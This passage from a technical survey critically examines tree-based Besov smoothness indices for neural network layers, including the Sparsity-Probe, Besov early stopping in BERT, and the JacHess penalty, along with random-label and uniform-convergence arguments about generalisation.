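is finite. Here ω(f, Ω) is the modulus of smoothness inside the region, measured in the L^τ norm, and p is the norm for the approximation error (2 in practice). The smoothness index is the largest such α. If the tree cuts the cube into ever smaller equal cubes, regardless of f, the definition reduces to a classical Besov space.

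Nobody could compute this sum directly for a layer with hundreds of features. The method relies on a theorem by Dekel and Leviatan (2005), in *Adaptive multivariate approximation using binary space partitions and geometric wavelets*, who introduced these wavelets. For a single tree, and under mild conditions, the sum is equivalent up to constant factors to the wavelet sparsity

N_τ = ( Σ (size of wavelet)^τ )^(1/τ).

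For p = 2, a short calculation shows how sparsity determines the slope. If N_τ is finite, the k-th largest wavelet has size at most N_τ · k^(−1/τ). If the wavelets are also orthogonal, the squared error after M terms is the sum of the squares of the remaining sizes, which is at most of order M^(1 − 2/τ). The error is therefore at most of order M^(−(1/τ − 1/2)), or M^(−α).

The wavelets in a forest are not orthogonal, since different trees cover the same space. Elisha and Dekel's proof instead assumes a fixed number ρ < 1 such that every region has at most ρ times the volume of any region it overlaps on the level above, including regions in other trees. Random trees can easily violate this assumption. For example, if one tree first cuts a feature at 0.1, and another cuts it at 0.9 and then at 0.8, the second tree's region from 0 to 0.8 is much larger than the first tree's region from 0 to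 0.1, which it overlaps on the level above.

The theorem also shows only that a function of smoothness α has an error that falls at least as fast as M^(−α). Inferring α from a measured slope requires the converse, and Elisha and Dekel say that they prove only "the first part of the characterization". The inference is reasonable because classical wavelet theory proves both directions, but for forests the converse remains an assumption.

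The estimation method was tested on a function with known smoothness, equal to 1 inside a disc in the plane and 0 outside. Covering the disc's edge with boxes of side h takes about M = 1/h boxes, and the approximation is wrong on an area of about h. The L² error is therefore about h^(1/2), or M^(−1/2), which gives α = 0.5. With enough sample points, the estimate settled at 0.51.

### Layers of different width

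Comparing a layer of 9,000 features with one of 200 makes sense only if the constants in the theory do not depend on the number of features. In the original equivalence, the constants do depend on it. For forests that predict a constant in each box, Elisha and Dekel remove this dependence by replacing the modulus of smoothness with the average distance between the labels in a region and their mean. They also prove that adding features that are always zero leaves N_τ unchanged, because the extra sides of the unit cube have length 1 and so every region keeps its volume.

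That proof extends the same trees to the larger space, while in practice one fits a new forest to each layer. Each cut commonly uses a random √n of the n features. If a single feature carries all the information, it is available at one cut in 10 when n = 100, but at only one in 100 when n = 10,000. A wide layer with many irrelevant features could therefore get a lower α than a narrow one that separates the classes equally well. In the disc test, adding eight features of pure noise did not change the estimate of 0.51, but eight is small compared with the width of most layers.

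### The Sparsity-Probe

Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2021), in *Sparsity-Probe*, estimate the index from N_τ instead of from the M-term error. Lowering τ gives more weight to small wavelets. With infinitely many wavelets there can be a critical value τ* below which N_τ is infinite, and the index is then

α = 1/τ* − 1/2.

They represent each label as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of its class. These labels are also equally far apart, so this is the same as using a simplex, apart from a change of scale.

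A real forest has finitely many wavelets, so N_τ is never infinite; it just becomes steeper as τ falls. Ben-Shaul and Dekel compute N_τ on a grid of values between 0 and 2, estimate its slope at each, and convert the slope to an angle, with −π/2 being a vertical drop. They estimate τ* by averaging all grid values whose angle is between 0.1 and 0.4 radians from vertical, meaning slopes between about −10 and −2.4. They use three trees with at most 15 levels of cuts and average the results over three training runs.

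These thresholds make the result depend on the scale of the labels. A single tree with 100 wavelets of size 0.1 each has N_τ = 0.1 · 100^(1/τ), and the procedure gives τ* of about 1.5 and α of about 0.17. Doubling all the distances between labels doubles N_τ and its slope, and α falls to about 0.08. By the definition, τ* is zero and α is unlimited in both cases, because the sum over a finite number of wavelets is always finite. Ben-Shaul and Dekel use the same label scale for every layer, so comparisons between layers can still be informative, but the value of α has little meaning by itself.

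The method was tested on three sets of points in the plane, each with two classes that no straight line can separate. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a layer's features, fails on all three.

| Dataset | τ* | α |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian quantiles | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Spiral | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Circles | 0.93 | 0.58 |

Under their theory, τ* is at most 1 for classes that meet along a smooth curve, so α is at least 0.5. The estimates are consistent with this, but all three datasets have the same kind of boundary, so they test the theory only for values of α close to 0.5.

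Ben-Shaul and Dekel explain the lower τ* for the circles by the wider gap between the two classes. But with any gap, finitely many boxes can separate the classes exactly, so τ* should be zero. The estimate seems to reflect roughly how many boxes the separation takes, which is useful to know about a layer but is not the index in the definition.

### Alpha and the smoothness in the theorems

Because α is based on volumes, it corresponds to s/d in the approximation theorems, not to s. *Smooth Sailing* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2022), which applies the index to BERT and ELECTRA, defines it by the classical integral, which gives s. Because that integral is intractable, the paper estimates the index with a forest, which gives a counterpart of s/d. BERT-base has 768 features per token, so s would be 768 times s/d if the correspondence is taken literally. This does not affect the paper's method, which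 compares layers of equal width. The paper also states that approximation and estimation errors in Besov spaces depend on "the properties of the representation space", but the theorems it cites, by Suzuki and Nitanda, are about a target function on the raw inputs.

With α = s/d, Suzuki's learning rate n^(−2s/(2s + d)) becomes n^(−2α/(2α + 1)). The theorem does not justify substituting α = 0.28 into this formula, which would give a rate of n^(−0.36), far better than the usual rates for images.

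The main problem is that the index for a late layer leaves out the difficulty of learning its features from raw inputs. Training also fits those features to the same labels. For example, a network could memorise random labels and have one feature per class in its last hidden layer, equal to 1 for training images with that label and 0 for the rest. A few cuts would separate the classes perfectly, so α would be unlimited, but the network would predict the labels of new images no better than chance. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks come close to this extreme.

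The substitution would fail even for a fixed target function. Suzuki's theorem requires s/d > 1/p − 1/2, where p is the integrability of the Besov space. In the tree-based space, α takes the place of s/d and τ takes the place of p, but 1/τ − 1/2 equals α by definition. The two sides are therefore equal, and the theorem's strict inequality does not hold.

The rate α does not determine the size of the error on its own. The fit also produces a constant c, which according to Elisha and Dekel absorbs the Besov norm and the number of trees. Two layers can have the same α even if one needs many times more wavelets than the other to reach the same error.

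### A slope over a chosen range

Elisha and Dekel prove that a function that is constant on each of finitely many separate boxes, and zero elsewhere, has unlimited smoothness for a suitable tree. They present this as a strength of the definition, since well-clustered classes should count as very smooth. But any finite set of distinct feature vectors fits this description, because each vector can have its own box. Under this definition, the index is therefore infinite for every layer of every network, including networks trained on random labels. The measured α is instead the average steepness of the error curve over a chosen range of M.

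In the 2017 experiments, Elisha and Dekel used up to 1,000 terms and, to save time, computed the error only at M = 10, 20, 30 and so on. On a logarithmic scale, 90 of these 100 values lie in the upper half of the range, above M = 100, so the fit depends mostly on that half. Suppose the error in the earlier example falls from 0.21 at M = 100 to 0.05 at M = 1,000. The slope is then 0.28 in the lower half and 0.62 in the upper half, and the least-squares fit gives about 0.54. Stopping at 100 terms would give 0.28 for the same layer.

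The cut-off is meant to keep wavelets that describe only noise out of the fit. The 2016 version sets it separately for each dataset by discarding wavelets that increase the error on examples left out of a tree's training sample. In 2017, Elisha and Dekel fixed it at 1,000 wavelets to study generalisation using only the training set. A fixed cut-off makes layers easier to compare, but 1,000 wavelets may capture nearly all the structure in one layer and only a small part of it in another.

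Statisticians have studied a similar difficulty in estimating unknown smoothness from noisy data, where a function can look smooth at every scale the data can resolve and be rough below it. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) proves that error bands for the whole function cannot adapt to unknown smoothness unless some functions are excluded. Statisticians usually assume self-similarity, which lets them infer the function's behaviour at fine scales from its behaviour at coarse ones. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (2018) adds that the bands always depend on how strong a version of this condition one assumes, even with unlimited data. Treating a slope between 10 and 1,000 terms as a property of the label function requires a similar assumption, and neither paper on layer smoothness tests it.

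### How the forest affects the result

Cuts on a single feature can produce only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose two classes lie on either side of the diagonal of a square. Boxes can follow the diagonal only in steps, so the smoothness index α is 0.5. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, a single cut separates the classes and α is unlimited. The weights of the next layer can undo such a rotation, so two networks could make identical predictions and have very different values of α.

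The effect grows with the number of features. In n dimensions, covering a boundary that depends on all the features takes about h^(−(n − 1)) boxes of side h, and the calculation used for the disc then gives α = 1/(2(n − 1)). For 200 features this is about 0.0025. A value of 0.2 in such a layer suggests that a few features contain most of the class information, or that the classes are far enough apart for a few cuts to separate them. Elisha and Dekel acknowledge that cuts along arbitrary hyperplanes might give a higher index, but all their experiments use cuts parallel to the axes.

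When wavelets from several trees are pooled, the slope up to a fixed M depends on the number of trees. Suppose each tree can reproduce the labels exactly with ten wavelets. With one tree, the error reaches zero at M = 10. With 100 trees, each wavelet contributes only a hundredth of its height to the average, so it takes 1,000 terms to complete the sum. The 2017 paper does not report the number of trees. The 2016 version avoids this dependence by fitting a slope to each tree and averaging the slopes, and in two examples the average stabilised after a relatively small number of trees.

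The two versions also define the size of a wavelet differently. In 2017 Elisha and Dekel replaced the number of examples in a region with its volume, but still averaged the error over examples. A region's share of the examples can differ greatly from its share of the volume when most images have values near zero on a feature, as often happens after a ReLU. If the cut between cats and dogs is at 0.2, the region with 60% of the images has only 20% of the volume. The larger wavelet is then 1.2 times the size of the smaller one when measured by examples, and three times when measured by volume. This difference can change the order in which wavelets enter the approximation, and therefore the slope. A single image with an unusually large activation can have the same effect, because scaling the feature to [0, 1] then moves the values of all the other images towards zero.

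### Roughness at each scale

Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, propose reporting roughness separately at each scale instead of giving one number. They choose an output of the network, such as the margin by which the correct class beats its strongest rival, and shift the input by a vector h of length r. They compute an m-th difference, as in the classical definition of Besov smoothness, and average its p-th power over inputs and directions of h. The p-th root of this average is the roughness at scale r.

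Kim and Kratsios recover a Besov norm by multiplying the roughness at each scale r by r^(−s), combining the results over the scales r, r/2, r/4 and so on, and adding the L^p norm of the output. They prove that the result is equivalent to the classical norm if the shifts are equally likely in all directions, the density of the inputs stays between two positive constants, and s is below m. The equivalence requires the full infinite sequence of scales, so no experiment can compute the norm completely. But they fix s in advance rather than estimating it, so they do not need to extrapolate a slope.

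One experiment compared the margins of image classifiers trained in six ways on CIFAR-10. The roughness relative to the average margin differed between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.3 at the largest scale, but by a factor of more than 10 at a shift of length 1/4, and the ranking of the classifiers depended on the scale. These measurements concern the network's output as a function of the pixels, so they cannot replace α as a description of a hidden layer. However, the same approach would work for the M-term error, because its slope could be reported separately for each range of M.

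## What experiments on layer smoothness found

If each layer of a trained classifier makes the classes easier to separate, the layer smoothness index α should rise from input to output. Elisha and Dekel tested this in 2017 on three small networks. Later studies examined whether α also distinguishes good networks from bad ones, and whether researchers can use it to decide when to stop training.

### The rise from layer to layer

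One of the three networks has four fully connected layers and classifies recordings of city sounds from the Urban8K dataset. The other two classify images and have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The CIFAR-10 network labels 86% of test images correctly, and the MNIST network fits 99.51% of its training images. In all three networks, α rises from layer to layer, even though the sound classifier gets only 61% of recordings right, so a steady rise is not enough to identify a good network.

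The layers of the CIFAR-10 network also get narrower, from 9,216 features to 2,304, 384, 192 and 10. This narrowing may explain part of the rise in α, because a forest that tries only a random subset of the features at each cut can give a wide layer a lower α than a narrow one.

Comparing the same network at different points in training avoids this problem, because its widths stay the same. In the CIFAR-10 network, α was higher after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) than after 20, so the extra training must have raised it.

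### Random labels

Following Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors, Elisha and Dekel next gave random labels to some of the training images. For each level of mislabelling, they trained a new network on the altered labels and measured α at its last inner layer.

| Images with random labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α on MNIST | 0.28 | 0.106 | 0.084 | 0.052 | 0.03 |
| α on CIFAR-10 | 0.204 | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.003 |

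Networks trained on wrong labels usually do worse on new images, and Elisha and Dekel present the result as a contribution to understanding generalisation. But random labels make the label function rougher on any set of features, including the raw pixels, before any training.

Suppose that a layer separates the ten true classes perfectly. With correct labels, a few dozen wavelets bring the error to zero. If a fraction q of the images then receive random labels, the same wavelets leave an error of

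√(1 − (1 − q)²)

times the starting value, which is 44% for q = 10% and 80% for q = 40%. To reduce it further, the forest has to isolate the wrongly labelled images singly or in small groups. For MNIST with q = 10% there are about 5,400 of them, since a tenth of the 6,000 random labels happen to be right, and Elisha and Dekel's fit stops at 1,000 wavelets. The error curve is therefore almost flat over most of the range and α is close to zero, although the features are exactly the same as before.

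The measured values fit this account. On both datasets, about two thirds of the total fall in α occurs as the share of random labels rises from 0 to 10%.

Two controls would help to separate the explanations: measuring α with the altered labels on the raw pixels, and doing the same on the features of a network trained on correct labels. If α fell as much in either case, the fall would not be evidence of what the network had learned. Elisha and Dekel report neither control, nor do they report how well the networks fitted the wrong labels. Complete memorisation would have given a high α, which suggests that these networks had not completely memorised the labels.

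One of Elisha and Dekel's aims was to detect the amount of mislabelling from the training data alone, and the cause of the fall in α does not matter for that purpose. However, α on CIFAR-10 barely changes between 20% and 30% mislabelling, and they report single values without showing how much α varies between training runs.

### Good and bad architectures

Ben-Shaul and Dekel made a wider set of comparisons in 2021, using their revised estimate of α and three training runs per network. Several tests use a seven-layer convolutional network and MNIST-1D, a version of MNIST in which the digits are short one-dimensional signals.

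| What varied | Dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (VGG-13, VGG-16, VGG-19) | CIFAR-10 | α rises with depth, but VGG-19 adds little to VGG-16 |
| Batch size (64, 128, 512) | MNIST-1D | α is lowest for 512 and slightly higher for 64 than for 128 |
| Activation function (five kinds) | MNIST-1D | α is highest for the ReLU, far lower for the sigmoid and worst for a step function |
| Stride of the fourth layer (2 or 5) | MNIST-1D | α drops sharply at the fourth layer when the stride is 5 |
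| Number of layers with batch normalisation | MNIST-1D | α rises with each layer added |

The test accuracies agree with α in the comparisons of depth, batch size, activation and normalisation. For the activation functions, the rankings by accuracy and by α are identical. This is a better result than that of the label-noise experiment, because every network in a comparison has the same labels and only the features differ.

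However, many of the poor networks probably cannot fit their training data either. With a stride of 5, a filter three positions wide skips two positions in every five. A step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust any layer before it. All the networks trained for 100 epochs, so the one with a batch size of 512 took an eighth as many steps as the one with 64 and may have needed more training. A network that fails on its training data will also fail on new data, and its training accuracy would already show this. Ben-Shaul and Dekel compare α with test accuracy but do not check whether training accuracy gives the same ranking. To show that α measures generalisation, one would have to compare networks that fit the training data equally well.

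The exact match for the activation functions is also less striking than it sounds. The step function and the sigmoid are known to cause problems, and a random ranking of the other three would be right one time in six.

The step function still provides a useful control, because the layers before it keep roughly their random starting weights, which leaves the network close to an untrained one. In this network α falls from layer to layer, so passing data through more layers is not enough to raise α in this architecture.

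Ben-Shaul and Dekel also suggest using α to find faulty layers. In their stride test, α dropped at the fourth layer, which they had altered. But it was also lower in the three unaltered layers before it, which they attribute to the fourth layer blocking the gradients. In the VGG networks, which work well, α usually dips at the max-pooling layers. A dip may therefore be harmless, and a fault in one layer can lower α in others.

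In another test, Ben-Shaul and Dekel compared α with ordinary clustering in two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. One was a variant of ResNet-18, a standard design. The other alternated between convolutional and fully connected layers, which destroys the spatial arrangement that convolutions rely on. They split each layer's features into ten clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the classes. Across the layers of the ResNet-18 variant, these scores had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with α, so α added little to a much simpler measurement. In the alternating network, α fell from layer to layer, and the correlation was about −0.4.

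They conclude that the clustering scores miss how the features get worse. This assumes that α, rather than the clustering scores, is right. Training a simple classifier on each layer's features and testing it on new images would provide an independent check.

### An earlier peak in language models

In a 2022 paper, revised in 2023, Jukić and Šnajder measured α in the base versions of the language models BERT and ELECTRA, which have 12 layers and about 110 million parameters each. Both models had already learned general features from large amounts of text (pre-training), and Jukić and Šnajder then trained them further on a specific task (fine-tuning).

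The five datasets covered three kinds of task. TREC-6 contains questions labelled with one of six types, such as questions about a person or a place, and TREC-2 keeps only two of those types. SUBJ contains sentences about films, labelled as subjective or objective. AGN-4 and AGN-2 contain news articles labelled by topic. Each experiment started with only 100 labelled examples and added 50 at a time, up to 1,000 or 2,000, and the model was fine-tuned afresh at every step.

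The table shows how α varied across layers under four training regimes. The scores are for BERT on TREC-6 with randomly chosen examples. Each score is the area under the curve of F1, a measure of classification accuracy, plotted against the number of labels. The maximum score is 1.

| Training | Where α is highest | Score on TREC-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs | Last layer, after a steady rise | 0.706 |
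| 15 epochs | Before the last few layers | 0.867 |
| Extra pre-training on the task's texts, then 15 epochs | Earlier still | 0.909 |
| 100 epochs, to force overfitting | Roughly equal in all layers | Not reported |

The steady rise that Elisha and Dekel associated with well-performing networks thus appears in the worst-performing of the three regimes that have scores. Jukić and Šnajder suspect, but do not test directly, that after brief training the deep layers rely on shortcuts, superficial features that happen to correlate with a label in a small training set.

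A simpler explanation is that the position of the peak reflects how far fine-tuning has progressed. Five epochs on 2,000 texts amount to 10,000 training examples, counting repeats, while Elisha and Dekel's CIFAR-10 network was trained on 2.5 million over 50 epochs. After so little fine-tuning, the early layers are probably still close to their pre-trained state. Jukić and Šnajder's stopping rule also computes α from the vector of a special marker at the start of each text. This vector is the same for every text before the first layer and gains information about the text only gradually, so α would probably rise with depth even without fine-tuning. Longer training can then spread information about the classes to lower layers, and after 100 epochs almost every layer contains it.

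Ben-Shaul and Dekel found a partly similar pattern on MNIST-1D, where the middle layers contributed more to the rise in α as training went on. But they trained their network from scratch on raw signals that do not separate the classes, so it needed most of its layers to build useful features. A pre-trained model may already have suitable features by its middle layers.

The small number of examples makes the estimates less reliable. A tree that isolates each of 100 texts has only 198 wavelets, compared with the 1,000 terms in the fits for images. BERT has 768 features per layer, and with so few texts some will separate the classes by chance. All layers have the same width and are tested on the same texts, so these problems affect them about equally and do not obviously explain why the peak moves. The equal width also avoids the problem of shrinking layers in the CIFAR-10 network.

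The scaling of the plotted values is a more serious concern. Jukić and Šnajder write that they normalised the scores "between 0 and 1 per layer". If they rescaled each layer separately across regimes, the peak could move even when α rises with depth in every regime. Suppose that brief training gives α = 0.20 in layer 6 and 0.60 in layer 12, while the better regime gives 0.22 and 0.55. After rescaling, brief training would score 0 in layer 6 and 1 in layer 12, and the better regime would score 1 and 0. The better regime would then seem to peak early, although its α more than doubles between the two layers. If they rescaled all the layers of a model together, the plot correctly shows how α changes with depth in each model, but not whether better regimes have smoother layers overall.

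The evidence linking an early peak to good performance also comes from only three regimes with scores. The best-scoring regime includes 50 epochs of extra pre-training, which could separately improve the score and move the peak.

### Stopping when the peak stops moving

Jukić and Šnajder turned the pattern into a rule for when to stop fine-tuning, called Besov early stopping. After each epoch, they compute α for every layer and check whether its peak has moved to an earlier layer. If it hasn't for two epochs in a row, they stop training and go back to the last epoch in which it moved to an earlier layer.

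They track the movement with the Fisher–Pearson skewness of the profile. This must be computed over the layer numbers, weighted by α, because shuffling the layers would not change the skewness of the 12 α values themselves. The weighted skewness is positive when most of the weight is in early layers.

Ordinary early stopping relies on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. The new rule doesn't need one, which is useful when labels are expensive. Jukić and Šnajder had this situation in mind because they were studying active learning, in which the current model helps choose which texts people label next. One common method, entropy sampling, picks the texts the model is least certain about.

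The table gives the scores for BERT with extra pre-training. It compares training for the full 15 epochs with Besov early stopping.

| Dataset | Random, 15 epochs | Random, early stopping | Entropy, 15 epochs | Entropy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-2 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.966 |
| SUBJ | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.954 |
| AGN-2 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| TREC-6 | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
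| AGN-4 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.908 |

Early stopping improves every score, with the largest gain for random sampling on TREC-6. In that setting, ELECTRA's score rises from 0.897 to 0.906. Results also vary less between runs. On TREC-6, the standard deviation averaged over models and methods falls from 0.0074 to 0.0027.

The paper also reports that early stopping makes active learning more effective. Across five methods and five datasets, active learning was significantly better than random sampling in 22 of 25 comparisons after 15 epochs, and in all 25 with early stopping. But its advantage did not grow in the three additional cases. It was 0.006 in each without early stopping, and with early stopping it was 0.006 in two and 0.005 in the third. With only five runs per method, a difference is significant only if the two sets of scores barely overlap, so a smaller spread is enough to make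 the same difference significant. On TREC-6, the advantage of entropy sampling shrank from 0.024 to 0.014 because random sampling gained more from early stopping. The early-stopping rule therefore seems to produce better and more consistent models with both active learning and random sampling.

It is unclear whether the stopping rule needs α, because the model it selects was compared only with the model from the last epoch. If 15 epochs are slightly too many, always stopping at epoch 12 might help as much, as might stopping when the training error levels off. TREC-6 comes with 452 validation examples, which Jukić and Šnajder left unused to keep the setting realistic. A single comparison using them would have shown how close the rule comes to ordinary early stopping.

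### When to stop labelling

Jukić and Šnajder's second rule is to stop labelling once the selected texts have a higher α than random texts in two consecutive steps. At each step, people label 50 newly selected texts, and the researchers compute α on these texts, averaged over the layers, before the model trains on them. A low value means that the model's features do not yet separate the texts by class, so the model can still learn from them. As labelling continues, α rises for the selected texts but stays level for random ones. Computing α on random texts would require labelling them too, so the researchers estimate it by resampling the initial 100 examples.

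Jukić and Šnajder measure the benefit as the number of extra labels random sampling would need to match the active-learning method, as a share of the dataset. With early stopping, entropy sampling saves 0.586 at the point where the rule stops, compared with an average of 0.385 over all steps. The best result, 0.645 against an average of 0.382, comes from their new method, which selects texts on which the model's features are most sensitive to the input. Without early stopping, one of the five methods saves almost the same at the stopping point as on average, 0.282 against 0.275.

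An average over all steps is an easy baseline to beat, because this measure of savings tends to grow as the learning curves flatten. Early on, random sampling might gain five percentage points from 100 more labels, so a lead of half a point saves ten labels. Near the end, it might gain only a tenth of a point from 100 more labels, so the same lead saves 500. Any rule that stops fairly late could therefore beat the average. Jukić and Šnajder acknowledge that they did not compare their rule with other stopping criteria.

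An obvious alternative measure would be the share of the 50 new texts that the model classifies correctly before training on them. This share should also rise as the model improves, and computing it does not require a forest.

### Penalising derivatives

The same two researchers later tried to make models smoother during training. Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, introduced a penalty called JacHess. It acts on the derivatives of each layer's features with respect to the vectors that represent the input words. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives, and the Hessian H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of the i-th feature. The penalty is the sum over all layers of

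λ · (‖J‖ + Σ ‖H_i‖),

where λ varies between layers, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and i runs over a small random sample of the layer's features, ten by default. Random projections give an estimate of these sizes without computing the full matrices.

JacHess controls how a layer's features vary with the input, whereas α describes how the labels vary with those features. Dividing all of a layer's features by ten reduces its penalty tenfold but does not change α, because the method for measuring α first scales every feature to between 0 and 1. A layer with the same output for every text would have no penalty, but its features would be useless for predicting labels. A gain from JacHess is therefore not evidence that a higher α improves generalisation, and the paper does not measure α in the penalised models.

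Jukić and Šnajder tested the penalty on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They used five runs and at most 10,000 training examples per task, and applied the penalty either to the training texts or to additional unlabelled ones. The table gives average scores.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty on training texts | Penalty on extra unlabelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|
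| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.694 | 0.724 | 0.739 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0.826 | 0.838 | 0.846 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 0.844 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.895 |

For the two largest models, most of the gain requires the extra texts. The texts alone do not explain it, because two older derivative penalties with the same texts left LLaMA-2 slightly below its unpenalised score. JacHess also made the models' predicted probabilities more accurate. On two-class tasks, it reduced the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome from 0.167 to 0.089 for LLaMA-2.

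More smoothing is not always better. The best version uses the smallest λ for the layers that were least smooth after pre-training, which preserves the existing differences between layers. Penalising those layers most strongly instead lowered LLaMA-2's average to 0.819, well below its score with no penalty. Sampling 50 features instead of ten for the second derivatives lowered the average from 0.895 to 0.880.

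Josip Jukić, first author on both papers, brought this work together in a doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025). The thesis compares JacHess with further methods, including extra pre-training on the task's texts, a natural comparison because it also uses unlabelled data. It reports that JacHess improves significantly on related regularisation methods and gives better results on texts from new domains, but takes about 22% longer to run with 1,000 unlabelled examples.

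Jukić notes that the stopping rules were tested mainly on classification and that the theoretical link between smoothness and the efficiency of active learning has not yet been established. Jukić also leaves open whether a smooth label function identifies the informative texts when some classes are much rarer than others.

### Correlation and intervention

Most of these experiments change something about a network or its data and then measure both α and accuracy. They can show that α correlates with accuracy, but not that raising α improves accuracy. Successful training could raise both, since a network that fits its labels usually also separates the classes in its late layers. Besov early stopping comes closest to an intervention, but it chooses among the epochs of a single run, so it changes the length of training as well as the smoothness profile.

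The networks are also small by current standards. BERT and ELECTRA are the largest in which these studies measured α, and LLaMA-2 has more than 60 times as many parameters. One reason is that measuring α takes a lot of computing power. Elisha and Dekel used cloud machines with 32 virtual processors and 244 GB of memory for their small networks, and expected layers with millions of features to need new methods. The results therefore support α as a rough indicator of whether a small classifier has learned to separate its classes, but it is unknown whether the patterns across layers hold in much larger models.

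In November 2026, Kim and Kratsios intervened more directly, on the smoothness of the network's output with respect to the pixels. During training they penalised second differences of the correct class's margin, for shifts of several lengths. On CIFAR-10 the penalty cut their measure of roughness from 0.18 to 0.06, and accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed (95.30% with the penalty, 95.31% without). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, roughness fell from 0.48 to 0.13 and accuracy dropped by 0.6 percentage points.

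The penalty helped on noisy images. In a standard test with noise-corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the penalised network reached 71.2%, compared with 63.4% for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding flat minima. In the CIFAR-100 test, accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise rose by more than 17 points. Smoother output thus improved performance on noisy images but not generalisation to ordinary ones. In a fourth set of networks, small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy on ordinary images by 1.1 points while the measured roughness stayed at 0.06.

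## How the theory compares with observed generalisation

Suzuki's theorem keeps estimation error small by allowing far fewer nonzero weights than examples. Ordinary image classifiers have far more weights than examples and still do well on new images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the architecture of such a classifier does little to limit what it can fit.

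### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing any training settings. The table gives accuracies without weight decay or random cropping.

| Network | Weights | Random labels, training | Random labels, test | True labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
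| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

An Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 labels when random noise replaced the images.

A short construction shows why a large enough network can fit any labels. Choose a direction a along which the n examples all have different positions a·x, and number the examples in order of position. Unit j outputs max(0, a·x − bj), where bj lies just below the position of example j and above that of example j − 1. Example 1 then activates only the first unit, example 2 only the first two, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights in order, choosing each to fit the next example's label without changing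 the outputs for earlier examples. This takes 2n + d weights, the number Zhang and colleagues give.

If a class F contains networks that fit any labels, the largest gap between training and test error over F is as large as it can be, so a bound based on that gap is useless. A bound based on the number of weights is no more useful. The estimation term in Suzuki's proof is roughly the number of nonzero weights divided by the number of training examples, n. For the small Inception network, this ratio is about 33, ignoring logarithmic factors.

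None of this contradicts Suzuki's theorem, because for large n the theorem covers only sparse networks that could not fit random labels. The experiment also does not show whether a network trained on the true labels is complicated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this distinction and concludes that useful bounds must also account for factors such as margins, norms, compression or the geometry of the data.

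The simpler accounts still fail when weight decay is included. With it, the Inception and fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, although AlexNet failed to converge. Turning off both weight decay and random cropping lowered Inception's accuracy on the true labels by only about three percentage points. However, weight decay penalises large weights without capping them, so a network can still fit random labels by using larger weights. Theorems based on the size of the solution, such as Zhang and Wang's, are therefore less vulnerable to this objection than theorems based on the number of weights.

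Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on data with only some of the labels randomised. The networks still fitted every label, and test error rose gradually towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing, as they randomised more labels. In Suzuki's setting, the best-fitting network does well because it averages out the noise. Zhang's networks instead fitted the noise exactly and still learned something useful from the labels that weren't randomised.

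### The argument against uniform convergence

A natural response is to shrink F to the networks that gradient descent produces. A uniform-convergence bound limits the largest gap between training and test error over a class, and after 2016 researchers proved many such bounds using the size of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of these bounds get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training images had a comfortable margin. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of nearly five. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values. With larger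 batches, the bounds behaved better.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which no two-sided bound of this type can work. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with a total variance of 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each of the n training examples. Its weights are then 2nu on the first part and the sum of the label-weighted noise vectors on the second.

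On a new input, the first part contributes 4y to the output, and the second part contributes random noise with a standard deviation of about 32·√(n/D). If D = 1,024n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on about three inputs in 100,000. On a training input, the noise vector also matches the copy of it in the weights, which adds about 32y, so the output is about 36y.

Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set changes the outputs to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. The bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, even if the class contains only trained classifiers with test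 error at most ε.

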